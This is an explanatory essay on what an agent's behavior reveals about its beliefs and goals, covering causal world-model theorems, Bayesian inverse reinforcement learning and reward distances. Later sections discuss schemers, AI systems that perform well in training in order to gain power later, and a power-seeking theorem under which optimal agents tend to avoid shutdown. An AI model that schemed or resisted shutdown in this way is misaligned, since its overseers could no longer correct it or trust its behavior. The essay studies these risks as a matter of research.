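An agent's choices depend on what it believes as well as what it wants. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a delivery drone that sets a pizza down on a highway because its map marks the highway as the customer's address. An observer who assumed the map was correct would conclude that the drone wanted to block traffic.

If the observer knows the goal, behavior can reveal the beliefs. Suppose a program predicts whether a road is wet and gets one point for each correct answer. Records show that the road is usually wet when a sprinkler is on. The sprinkler may wet the road, or a faulty sensor may turn the sprinkler on when the road is wet. We tell the program that we will switch the sprinkler on ourselves, and it predicts a wet road. We then tell it that with probability α we will dry the road instead, and we gradually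 raise α. The program switches its prediction to "dry" when α reaches 0.375.

At that point, the program's model must assign equal probability to a wet road and a dry road. If the sprinkler wets the road with probability p, then 0.625 × p = 0.5, so p is 0.8. A similar test with the sprinkler off might give a probability of 0.1. The program therefore acts as though the sprinkler wets the road. If it had learned the other explanation, switching the sprinkler on or off wouldn't change the probability it assigns to a wet road.

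Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, use switches like these to prove a general theorem. They assume that the agent's utility is known and that the agent faces a single decision, which doesn't affect the variables its utility depends on, as in prediction tasks. Someone can change any variable in the environment by fixing it or by applying a function to its values, can combine such changes at random, and tells the agent what has changed. If the agent responds optimally to all of these changes, its choices determine the causal graph and joint probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility, directly or indirectly, including those the agent never observes.

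The theorem holds for "almost all" diagrams, meaning that exceptions require exact coincidences. For example, if a variable affects how widely an outcome varies but not its average, changing that variable would never change the best decision.

The probabilities can still be recovered approximately if the agent is imperfect. If its expected utility is always within δ of the best possible, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. For example, if the program's expected score can fall short by up to 0.05 points, it might switch its prediction when the chance of a wet road is anywhere from 47.5% to 52.5%, and our estimate of p would be between 0.76 and 0.84. Effects smaller than the error can disappear from the recovered graph.

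The theorem assumes that the observer can find the agent's exact policy under any change. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments an observer would need if each showed only one sampled action. He also points out that the theorem shows only that the causal model can be worked out from the agent's policy, not whether or how the agent represents it internally. The restriction to decisions that don't affect the environment now seems unnecessary, since Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a similar result without it.

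The assumption that the utility is known is harder to drop. If the program got three points for correctly predicting a wet road and one for a dry road, it would switch when the chance of a wet road fell to 25%. A switch at an α of 0.375 therefore fits either a strong belief in the sprinkler (p = 0.8) with equal points or a weaker belief (p = 0.4) with these unequal points. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, behavior always fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world.

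We could try to separate the two by telling the program that we will wet the road with probability β and dry it otherwise. The program would switch its prediction at a β of 50% if the points are equal and at 25% if they are unequal. But this works only if the program believes the odds we give it, so we have replaced an assumption about its goal with one about its beliefs.

### Predicting choices in a new environment

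Richens and Everitt's observer sees how the agent responds to every possible change. Most observers see an agent in one environment and want to know what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much these observers can predict. The paper assumes that the utility is known, that the agent maximizes it according to its own model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the environment where it was observed. It calls such an agent *grounded*.

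In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Whether a patient recovers also depends on blood pressure, a variable Z that is either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but neither the AI nor the observer can tell which type a patient is. The AI will now treat patients who take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. The table shows two models of the world that make the same predictions for patients who don't take the second drug.

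| Patient type | Z without the drug | Recovers without the drug | Recovers with the drug (first model) | Recovers with the drug (second model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | With treatment 1 only | With treatment 1 only | With treatment 1 only |
| 2 | 0 | With treatment 1 only | With neither | With treatment 0 only |
| 3 | 0 | With treatment 0 only | With treatment 1 only | With treatment 0 only |
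| 4 | 1 | With either | With either | With either |
| 5 | 0 | With neither | With treatment 1 only | With treatment 0 only |

In the first model, 80% of patients who take the drug recover with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0, so an AI with this model will choose treatment 1. In the second, 40% recover with treatment 1 and 80% with treatment 0, so an AI with this model will choose treatment 0. Since both models fit everything the observer has seen, the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

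The data narrow the possibilities. The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, because their Z is already 1. Treatment 1 helps type 1 and makes no difference to type 4, so these two types together give it an advantage of 0.2 in the overall recovery rate. For the other three types, 60% of patients, the AI could believe anything about the drug's effects. If it believes that they all recover only with treatment 0, treatment 1 has an overall advantage of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If it believes that they all recover only with treatment 1, that advantage is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, or −0.8 for treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues calculate these same bounds of −0.4 and −0.8. Either treatment could have the advantage, so the observer can't rule out either one.

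The same reasoning shows when the observer can rule out a treatment. Let q be the share of patients whose Z is already 1, and let g be the advantage of treatment 1 among them. The AI is certain to prefer treatment 1 exactly when qg is greater than 1 − q, because the known advantage then outweighs anything the AI could believe about the other patients. In the example, q is 0.4 and g is 0.5, so qg is 0.2, which is less than the 0.6 given by 1 − q. With the same g, the condition holds only if more than two thirds of patients already have a Z of 1. Since g can't be more than 1, the observer can never rule out a treatment if q is half or less.

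This makes prediction harder as the number of changed variables grows. Suppose the new environment fixes several independent variables, each at a value it already has 90% of the time. With six variables, all six already have those values in 53% of cases, so the observer could still rule out a decision if the advantage were large enough. With seven, the figure is 48%, and no data from the original environment could rule out any decision.

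Data from other environments can help. If the observer knows that the AI is also grounded in an environment where six of the seven variables were already fixed, only the seventh matters, so q goes back up to 90% and an advantage of just over 0.11 is enough. Bellot and colleagues prove that combining environments in this way gives tighter bounds.

They also calculate how the bounds change under weaker assumptions. Each bound in the table below is the lowest advantage the AI could believe a treatment has. A bound above zero would mean the AI is certain to prefer that treatment, and −1 means the observer knows nothing.

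| What the observer knows | Lower bound for treatment 1 | Lower bound for treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Z is fixed at 1 and the AI is grounded | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| As above, but the AI's beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI is grounded and Z is 1 for 90% of the new patients, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Z is fixed at 1, but the AI pursues its own measure of recovery, which agrees with at least 90% of real recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
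| Something affecting Z has changed, but not how | −1 | −1 |

The fourth row covers an AI with a slightly wrong goal, like the CoinRun network. The observer can bound what such an AI will do only by assuming something about how closely its goal matches the intended one. If the two could be completely unrelated, both bounds would be −1. In the last row, the AI knows only that something has changed, and no amount of data from the original environment can rule out any decision.

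### Recovering part of a world model

Agents that pursue goals with many steps reveal their beliefs in another way. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that if an agent does well at every goal of up to n steps, an observer can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no real agent is this good at everything. They prove that, for any permitted failure rate, an imperfect agent of a standard type will exceed that rate on some sufficiently long goal. To illustrate, an agent that is 99% as good as possible at one step would be only 5% as good as possible at a goal that required the step 300 times in a row. They therefore look at one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition.

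Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 73% of the time, and we let it make nine attempts. We first ask it to choose between two goals, opening the door exactly zero times or exactly once. We then offer one or two, two or three, and so on. A competent robot will choose the larger number in each pair up to six or seven, but will choose seven over eight. It therefore acts as though each push has a 70% to 80% chance of opening the door, so we estimate 75%.

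In general, n attempts divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 equal intervals, so if the robot always chooses correctly, the error is at most 1/(2(n + 1)), which is 0.05 for nine attempts and 0.01 for 49. Making this limit ten times smaller takes about ten times as many attempts, whereas under the 2025 result it would take a hundred times as many. If the robot's chance of success can be up to 5% below the best possible, the limit with 49 attempts rises to about 0.025 for a transition with a probability of one half, and more attempts can't bring it below about 0.014.

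Checking every transition is still impractical in a large environment. With ten yes/no variables and four actions, there are 4,194,304 possible transitions, so observing 49 choices for each would take about 205 million choices in total. But an observer may need to check only a few transitions. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a web task depends on logging in or submitting a checkout form, and errors in the agent's model of other pages may not matter. They also prove that any model we construct from the agent's behavior will differ from the real environment on transitions that do not pass their test.

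Their test compares the agent's choices with the true transition probability, so an observer can use it to confirm that an agent is right about a step only if the observer already knows that probability. Otherwise, the observer can only estimate what the agent acts as though it believes.

### How far the comparison with Markov equivalence goes

In some respects, influence diagrams that lead to the same behavior are like causal graphs in the same Markov equivalence class. Before anyone interferes with the sprinkler or the road, the best prediction is the same whichever one affects the other. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* points out that ordinary influence diagrams represent conditional independences, which are enough for making decisions but not for representing causes. So if a decision doesn't affect the other variables, we can replace their causal graph with any other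 in its Markov equivalence class, adjust the probabilities to match, and get the same optimal behavior. The number of diagrams that share that behavior is therefore at least the number of graphs in the class.

Interventions also split both kinds of group, and in both cases the observer may lack far fewer facts than there are possibilities.

The comparison fails because behavior depends on the strengths of effects as well as the arrows, and Markov equivalence ignores those strengths. The medical AI's two models could have the same arrows and still lead to opposite choices. Conversely, a CoinRun agent that cared a little about the coin and a great deal about moving right could behave just like one that didn't care about the coin at all, even though their diagrams differ. Only a test where reaching the coin took a small enough detour would distinguish them.

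In a system without hidden variables or loops, interventions can reveal every arrow between the variables, but they may not reveal an arrow into a utility node. For example, a person may dislike rain but be unable to do anything about it, so the dislike doesn't affect their behavior. Kenton and colleagues' method avoids this problem by assuming that the agent's decisions can affect every utility. However, a utility and its negative depend on the same variables, so Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity between maximizing one and minimizing the other doesn't affect the diagram. An observer can therefore learn which variables matter to an agent without knowing whether it is trying to increase or decrease its utility.

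There appears to be no theorem counting the influence diagrams that share a given behavior, as Gillispie and Perlman's work does for causal graphs that share the same independences. The closest work may be *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2014), which is about an agent that has to predict another agent's actions. The paper starts from a list of possible models of the other agent and groups those that lead to the same behavior throughout or, more coarsely, to the same action at a particular step. This shortens the list without losing anything needed for the prediction, but it doesn't count the diagrams outside the list that would belong in each group.

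## From possible goals to probable goals

An observer who has narrowed an agent's goals to a feasible set may also want to know which of those goals are likely. This requires a *measure*, a rule that gives every set of goals a weight. Counting the goals isn't enough, because goals on a finite list need not be equally likely and there are infinitely many reward functions.

Two measures can both look neutral and still give different probabilities for the same range of goals. Suppose a robot's bonus for staying in the hall is somewhere between 0.01 and 10. If all values are equally likely, the chance that the bonus is below 1 is about 10%. If the ranges 0.01 to 0.1, 0.1 to 1 and 1 to 10 are equally likely, the chance is 67%.

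The same thing happens with whole reward functions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that giving equal weight to all rewards within a fixed range gives unequal weight to policies. In the two-state environment from an earlier section, staying in both states was optimal for only 2.4% of reward functions. Lazzati and Metelli prefer measures that make every deterministic policy equally likely, which would raise that figure to 25% but would no longer give rewards equal weight.

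### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning makes the choice of measure explicit. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a *prior*, which gives the probability of each reward function R before the observer sees any behavior. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed actions if R is the agent's reward. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the *posterior*, the probability of R after the observations:

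P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × Π_i [ exp(αQ*(s_i, a_i)) / Σ_b exp(αQ*(s_i, b)) ].

The product runs over the observed state-action pairs, Q* is the value of an action under R if the agent acts optimally afterward, and a larger α means the agent chooses high-value actions more reliably. This is the Boltzmann-rational rule from earlier sections.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors for different problems. An observer with no information might use a uniform prior within some range. If most states probably have negligible rewards, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior centered on zero fits better. For an adventure game, they use a prior that links the rewards of similar states, because once the player has the treasure, states that differ only in whether a door is locked should have similar rewards.

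Computing the posterior used to be practical only for small problems, because testing each candidate reward meant working out the best policy for it. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) instead estimate a distribution over the optimal action values, Q*, and then calculate the rewards from it in one step. Theirs is the first Bayesian method to learn from raw pixels, in two Atari games. It reduces the computation needed for the posterior but doesn't make the reward identifiable.

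### What unlimited data leave to the prior

Suppose a survey records people's ages in completed years, and the average is 40. The true average age is between 40 and 41. Surveying more people makes the 40 more precise but doesn't help locate the true average within that year. Jiang (2016), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, proves that in problems like this, where the data can't identify the answer, the posterior approaches the prior restricted to the region that the data allow. Inside that region, the relative probabilities are whatever the observer assumed at the start.

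For a soft-optimal agent, the directions in which the set of possible goals never narrows are the n dimensions of potential shaping. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that the likelihood is constant along them. The prior can still make some goals that differ only along these dimensions more probable than others, and the two-state example shows how much this matters.

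In that example, the agent is giving up immediate reward to reach B only if B is worth over 1.54 more than A. Suppose the observer knows the policy exactly and starts with independent Gaussian priors for the four rewards, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The posterior for how much more B is worth than A then has a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.74, so the probability that the agent is giving something up to reach B is 13%. If the priors have a standard deviation of 10, the probability is 45%. Observing this agent further in this environment would not bring the two probabilities closer.

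Some beliefs about an agent's goals don't change however much of its behavior we observe. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent likes rain, and considers this unrelated to its other preferences. If the agent can't affect the rain, the observer's estimate will still be 50% after a million observations.

An observer who has to act without data from other environments can average over the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the posterior's mean reward has the lowest expected loss. This is true because a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of the individual rewards, so averaging the rewards also averages the totals.

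However, the mean reward isn't always a good description of the agent. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an objection by Choi and Kim, who found that the best policy for the mean reward can conflict with the agent's observed behavior. This happens because the Boltzmann rule gives some probability to rewards under which the agent was making mistakes. It can't happen if we assume the agent is strictly optimal, because a policy that is optimal for every possible reward is also optimal for their average.

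### Keeping options open

Suppose an agent can go Left, toward a single end state, or Right, toward a junction where it can choose among N end states. Each end state takes two steps to reach, the agent stays there forever, and only end states give rewards. The agent is strictly optimal, and under the observer's prior, the rewards of the N + 1 end states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution.

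Each end state is then equally likely to be the best, so Right is optimal for N/(N + 1) of reward functions. Observing an event with probability p gives log₂(1/p) bits of information, so seeing the agent go Right gives log₂((N + 1)/N) bits.

| End states on the right (N) | Right is best | Bits from seeing Right | Bits from seeing Left | Bits from the later choice at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
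| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.415 | 2 | 1.585 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.152 | 3.32 | 3.17 |
| 99 | 99% | 0.015 | 6.64 | 6.63 |

With more options on the right, going Right reveals less about the agent's goal, because almost any goal would lead it there. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the observer initially expects the left end state to be worth 0.5. Seeing the agent go Right lowers this to 0.4 with 3 options on the right, but only to 0.495 with 99. The agent reveals more later, at the junction, when it picks one option and gives up all the others. An observer who can watch only one choice should therefore watch the one that rules out the most options.

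The preference for Right is a simple case of a more general result. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines the *power* of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there. It is calculated by taking the best total reward the agent can achieve from the state under each reward function, leaving out the reward for the state itself, averaging over a distribution of reward functions, and rescaling the result. With uniform rewards, the power of the junction is N/(N + 1), the expected value of the best of N draws. The power on the left is 0.5 for any N.

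Their proof uses symmetry. If a reward function makes Left better, swapping the reward of the left end state with that of one fixed end state on the right makes Right better. Swapping back recovers the original, so no two reward functions lead to the same swapped one. So at least as many of the ways to assign a given set of rewards to the states favor Right as favor Left. In this example, if the rewards are all different, exactly N/(N + 1) of the assignments favor Right.

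Turner and colleagues prove that the argument holds whenever the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, given some conditions on how the two sets overlap. They also prove a version for agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. Such agents tend to avoid shutdown, because it is a single end state and staying on usually leaves many others within reach. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favor staying alive, although most of them do not resemble the game's score.

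The theorems assume a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, an optimal agent, and rewards that depend only on the state. Without the last assumption, the agent could care far more about going Left or Right for its own sake than about where it ended up, and the share favoring Right would then fall toward one half. Turner and colleagues also give an environment where optimal behavior tends not to seek power, because doing so is a detour for most reward functions.

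The meaning of "most" also depends on how the rearrangements of the rewards are weighted, and the theorems weight them all equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. If designers had deliberately given the left end state the highest reward, the agent would go Left despite the 99 alternatives.

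### Counting arguments about AI goals

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of a counting argument: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The best-known example concerns *schemers*, AI systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, imagines training a system to collect gold coins. To do well without scheming, the system needs a fairly specific goal, such as getting gold coins. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, because any of these goals could give it a reason to do well in training until it had more power. More goals therefore lead to scheming than to good performance without scheming.

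Carlsmith distinguishes two versions of the argument. The *strict* version concludes that training will probably produce a schemer. The *hazy* version concludes only that this possibility deserves substantial weight, because it could happen in so many ways. He relies mainly on the hazy version, which he admits is unprincipled. He also notes that a space of goals needs a measure rather than a count.

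We can test the strict version by treating the left end state as the intended goal and the N end states on the right as goals that would make a system scheme. If all N + 1 goals are equally likely, the probability of a schemer is N/(N + 1), or 99% when N is 99. Carlsmith himself doubts this reasoning because training may favor one class of goals as a whole. Similarly, if we don't know whether Bob prefers Mexican or Chinese food, we can't infer much about where he ate from the fact that his area has ten times as many Chinese restaurants. If we give the two classes of goals equal weight, the probability of a schemer is 50%, whatever N is.

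Training could also overcome a large imbalance. In another of Carlsmith's examples, there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, but each step of training can halve the number of remaining goals, so about 100 extra steps could offset the imbalance. With 99 goals on the right, seven doublings of the odds in favor of the left goal would make it the more likely one. The number of doublings needed grows only with the logarithm of N. But something in training has to favor the left goal, and the reward can't if a schemer earns exactly the same reward. Carlsmith suggests that training might select against the extra reasoning involved in scheming.

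Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning makes false predictions about neural networks. One network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that fit those examples has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of them give wrong answers to other problems, yet networks trained this way do learn to add. Networks can also represent functions like these, since other researchers deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on the training data and little better than chance on new data.

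Their deeper objection is that a count depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose N is 3, and we split one of the end states on the right into 97 versions that differ only in wall color. The agent's situation hasn't changed, but there are now 99 end states on the right. If we treat their rewards as independent, the share favoring Right rises from 75% to 99%. If the agent doesn't care about wall color, the 97 versions have the same reward and the share stays at 75%.

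*What goals will AIs have?* sorts the possible goals of a future AI system into six groups, including following its written specification, doing what its developers intended, and seeking reward. The essay doesn't propose giving the groups equal weight, and the number of groups doesn't justify doing so, because goals can be divided up in many ways. Equal weights would give the first two groups, which are the closest to what developers want, a combined probability of one third.

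Belrose and Pope also argue that goals are only a way of describing patterns in behavior, so it makes no sense to draw a goal at random and derive the behavior from it. Counting behaviors instead of goals changes the result. The Left–Right environment has 2N deterministic policies, if we include what an agent that goes Left would have done at the junction, and half of them go Left. But weighting behaviors equally fails in the addition example, so it isn't a safe default either. Belrose and Pope reject all such equal weightings and put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That figure needs evidence about what training favors, which the failure of a counting argument doesn't provide.

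Some people who replied to their essay agree that a uniform measure is wrong and propose a better one. One argues that counting and simplicity are the same thing, because a simple rule leaves more of a network's parameters free to take any value. Counting parameter settings instead of functions would then favor simple functions such as addition, as the evidence suggests.

Suppose a string of ten bits determines the agent's goal. If the first bit is 0, the agent goes Left and the other nine bits have no effect, and if it is 1, those nine bits pick an end state on the right. Half of the 1,024 strings send the agent Left, whether N is 3 or 99. If the ten bits are instead a number that selects one of 100 end states, with each state getting an almost equal share of the strings, only about 1% send the agent Left. Counting and simplicity agree within each scheme, but the schemes give different answers.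 Armstrong and Mindermann's problem with choosing a programming language therefore applies here too.

For neural networks, though, the network's design and training determine the coding scheme, so it isn't arbitrary. Carlsmith describes work by Chris Mingard and collaborators suggesting that, in some settings, training behaves roughly like choosing random initial parameters repeatedly until the network fits the data. The distribution of initial parameters then acts as a prior, which researchers can study by sampling networks.

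Another reply is that most goals are bad under every reasonable measure, not only the uniform one. In the Left–Right example, let the left goal be w times as likely as each of the others. The probability of Right is then N/(N + w), so the claim holds only if w is smaller than N. With 99 goals on the right, a w of 10 gives 91% and a w of 1,000 gives 9%. We can find N by counting goals, but not w. A critic of this reply gives the example of a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

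CoinRun gives some evidence about w. Many strange goals would have fitted the training levels with randomly placed coins, but training evidently favored the intended goal over most of them. Defenders of the counting argument answer that CoinRun networks were far too simple to scheme. A capable schemer would also collect the randomly placed coins, so adding such levels would not rule it out. Because this kind of data can't separate the schemer from a system with the intended goal, their relative probability depends on the prior that training supplies.

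### Picking a single reward

Many methods choose one member of the feasible set instead of computing a full posterior. They still depend on a measure, often an unstated one. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that most non-Bayesian methods amount to finding the most probable reward under some prior and some measure of fit.

*Maximum-margin* methods choose the reward that makes the observed behavior beat the alternatives by as much as possible. Ng and Russell's version also penalizes large rewards. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, for an optimal agent with a fully known policy, this version gives the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which assumes that most rewards are close to zero and a few are large.

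In the Left–Right example, suppose the agent goes Right and picks the first end state. If rewards must be between 0 and 1, the margin is widest when that state is worth 1 and all the others 0. With a uniform prior and N = 3, the posterior mean is 0.8 for the chosen state and 0.4 for each of the others. Both rewards explain the agent's choice, but they give different predictions if the agent must then choose between one of the other end states and a gamble that leads to its favorite with probability p and otherwise to a state worth 0. The maximum-margin reward predicts that the agent will gamble however small p is, while the mean reward predicts this only if p is above 50%. Amin and Singh make the general point that when a rule selects one reward after a first experiment, a second experiment can disprove that reward.

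*Maximum-entropy* methods start from the agent's average behavior, such as how much of a driver's route is on highways. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) use the most random distribution over routes that matches these averages, to avoid assuming any other regularity in behavior. If nothing in the environment is random, the probability of each route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Different rewards can produce the same distribution, so the method doesn't always identify a single reward.

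The method also assumes that an agent with no preferences would take every route equally often, so the result depends on how the observer counts routes. Suppose an agent goes Left half the time, and the observer's only feature is whether it ends up on the left. With one end state on the left and N on the right, the inferred reward for Left is the natural logarithm of N, which is 1.1 when N is 3 and 4.6 when N is 99. Splitting one of three end states on the right into 97 versions with different wall colors would make the agent seem to want the left end state about four times as much, even though it still goes there half the time.

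## Consequences for learning human values

Suppose a robot orders breakfast for the person from an earlier section who chose a muffin over a cake and a bad vegetable soup. Its only information is that she always picks the muffin. The table shows her true rewards, two wrong guesses at them, and how much reward she would lose if the robot acted on each guess, with the full menu and after the muffins sell out.

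| Reward the robot acts on | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Loss with the full menu | Loss without muffins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cake and soup reversed | 1 | −1 | 0.99 | 0 | 1.99 |
| Cake slightly ahead | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 | 0 |

The reversed reward fits her choice perfectly and does no harm until the muffins run out and the robot serves her soup. Although the last reward doesn't fit her choice, it never leaves her more than 0.01 worse off.

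### Harmless and costly ambiguity

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether ambiguity about the reward function matters. The ambiguity is harmless if all reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same result for whatever we want to compute from them, such as the best policy. The learner can then pick any reward function that fits the data and still get the right result.

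Demonstrations pass this test when the robot stays in the same environment and knows the person's choice rule. If the person is soft-optimal, all the rewards that fit her behavior rank all policies identically. If she is strictly optimal, those rewards are only guaranteed to have the same best policies, and this requires the robot to assume that she takes each of the best actions at least some of the time. Without that assumption, a reward of zero for every dish also fits, and a robot with that reward might serve soup even when there are muffins.

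The ambiguity becomes a problem when the options change, as they do when the muffins run out. A change in the transition probabilities or the discount factor can also make it a problem, as an earlier section showed.

A more capable machine can have the same effect. Suppose a vacuum cleaner has two settings, off and a speed of 1, and its owner always chooses 1. She values a speed of s at s − 0.2s², because the noise bothers her more and more as the speed rises. A learner that ignores noise and values a speed of s at s would also choose 1. With a new motor that can reach 2, the learner would still do well by choosing 2, which she values at 1.2. With a motor that can reach 10, the learner would choose 10, which she values at −10, although she would most prefer a speed of 2.5, which she values at 1.25.

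*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) quotes Stuart Russell's general version of this point, that a system whose objective leaves out some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Soares also describes a 2002 experiment in which a search algorithm had to design an oscillating circuit. It instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby machines. The experimenters hadn't thought of that option, so the goal they had written didn't penalize it.

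The danger of better optimization is that a stronger search will find options the data never covered. If the options stay the same and every reward that fits the data ranks all policies identically, a machine can optimize any of those rewards to any degree without this danger.

### How far apart two rewards are

To measure how much harm a wrong reward could cause, we need a distance between reward functions. Comparing their numbers directly doesn't work, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing the best policy, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are close together but make opposite behavior optimal.

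Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, solve this by standardizing both rewards before comparing them. The calculation has three steps.

The first step removes potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which don't affect how policies compare. One way to do this is to choose any fixed policy, work out its value V in each state, and replace the reward for each state and action with the expected value of

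R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′).

Suppose the fixed policy in the earlier two-state environment is to stay forever. The journey and destination rewards then become the same reward, which gives 0 for staying, 13.86 for moving from A and −13.86 for moving from B.

The second step divides the result by its size, such as the square root of the sum of its squared values, so that the units don't matter. A result that is zero everywhere stays unchanged. The third step measures the distance between the two standardized rewards. In Skalse and Abate's version, the first step picks the smallest equivalent reward and the third takes half the straight-line distance. This gives the scale from earlier sections, on which 1 means that two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders.

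If the breakfast menu is the same every day, picking the smallest equivalent reward means subtracting the average from all three numbers. The true reward becomes (0.67, 0.66, −1.33), and dividing by its size of 1.63 gives (0.411, 0.405, −0.817). The same steps turn the reversed reward into (0.411, −0.817, 0.405), which is at a distance of 0.86 from the true reward. The reward with cake slightly ahead is at a distance of only 0.004.

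The distance limits how much a person can lose. Let J₁ be a policy's expected total under the true reward and J₂ its expected total under the learned one. Suppose a machine switches from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because the learned reward rates π₂ at least as highly. Skalse and colleagues prove that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × distance,

where max J₁ and min J₁ are the totals of the best and worst policies under the true reward. The constant U depends on the environment and the version of the distance, but not on the two rewards. The bound covers any such switch, however hard the machine optimizes.

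A U of 2.31 is enough for a menu of three dishes. The true rewards run from −1 to 1, a range of 2, so with cake slightly ahead the person can lose at most 2.31 × 2 × 0.0043, or about 0.02 a day. She would lose almost that much if the robot replaced her muffin with a lottery that gave her cake 99.5% of the time and soup otherwise. For the reversed reward, the limit is about 4, which is larger than the whole range and so rules out no possible loss.

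The worst-case loss also has a lower bound. For any true reward and learned reward, some change of policy that does not lower the learned reward lowers the true reward by at least a fixed fraction of its range times the STARC distance between the two. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance that gives both upper and lower bounds of this kind must match STARC to within constant factors.

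Skalse and colleagues tested how well such distances correlate with actual losses, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation was 0.856 for one STARC distance, 0.873 for another, and 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier measure that ignores transition probabilities.

The distance is harder to measure in large environments because it has to be estimated from samples. In a simulated task where a robot arm reaches for a target, the estimated distance between two rewards that differed only by potential shaping was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimate for two opposite rewards was 1.71, on a scale up to 2. The method still ranked four alternative rewards in the expected order, but errors this large would make the bound useless.

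A learner can measure how far apart the rewards in the feasible set are, but not how far its own estimate is from the true reward, which it doesn't know. For a soft-optimal person, the distance between feasible rewards is 0 in the original environment and can be as large as 1 in a new one.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

People can tell a machine what they want in ways other than demonstration. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows what would remain undetermined about the reward even with unlimited data of several kinds. The table applies its theorems to an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, where a reward that depends on the state, action and next state has 40,000 dimensions. The calculations assume that every transition is possible, that every run starts in the same state, and that the learner knows how noisy the person's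 choices are.

| Evidence | What it leaves open | Free dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a strictly optimal person with one best action in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions best | 40,000 |
| Demonstrations by a soft-optimal person | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | 39,700 |
| Error-free comparisons of whole runs | At least potential shaping and the units | At least 101 |
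| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping | 100 |
| Exact scores for whole runs | Potential shaping that leaves the starting state alone | 99 |
| Error-free comparisons of short clips | At least the units | At least 1 |
| Noisy comparisons of short clips | Nothing | 0 |

Comparisons are much better than demonstrations for learning a person's values because they reveal the person's preferences about outcomes as well as actions. The basketball player who wants to score and the one who wants to miss take the same shots, but they would give opposite answers if asked whether they prefer a hit or a miss.

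Short clips also reveal potential shaping. Shaping never affects a comparison between whole runs from the same start, but it can change the totals of two clips by different amounts if they end in different places. Suppose a person compares one-step clips from state A, with a noise level of 1. Under the journey reward, she prefers the clip with the move in 80% of comparisons, and under the destination reward in only 40%. But these comparisons reveal shaping only if she judges what happens in the clip and ignores where it leads, which may be hard. The zero in the last row also requires clips of different lengths, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any answer if all the clips are equally long.

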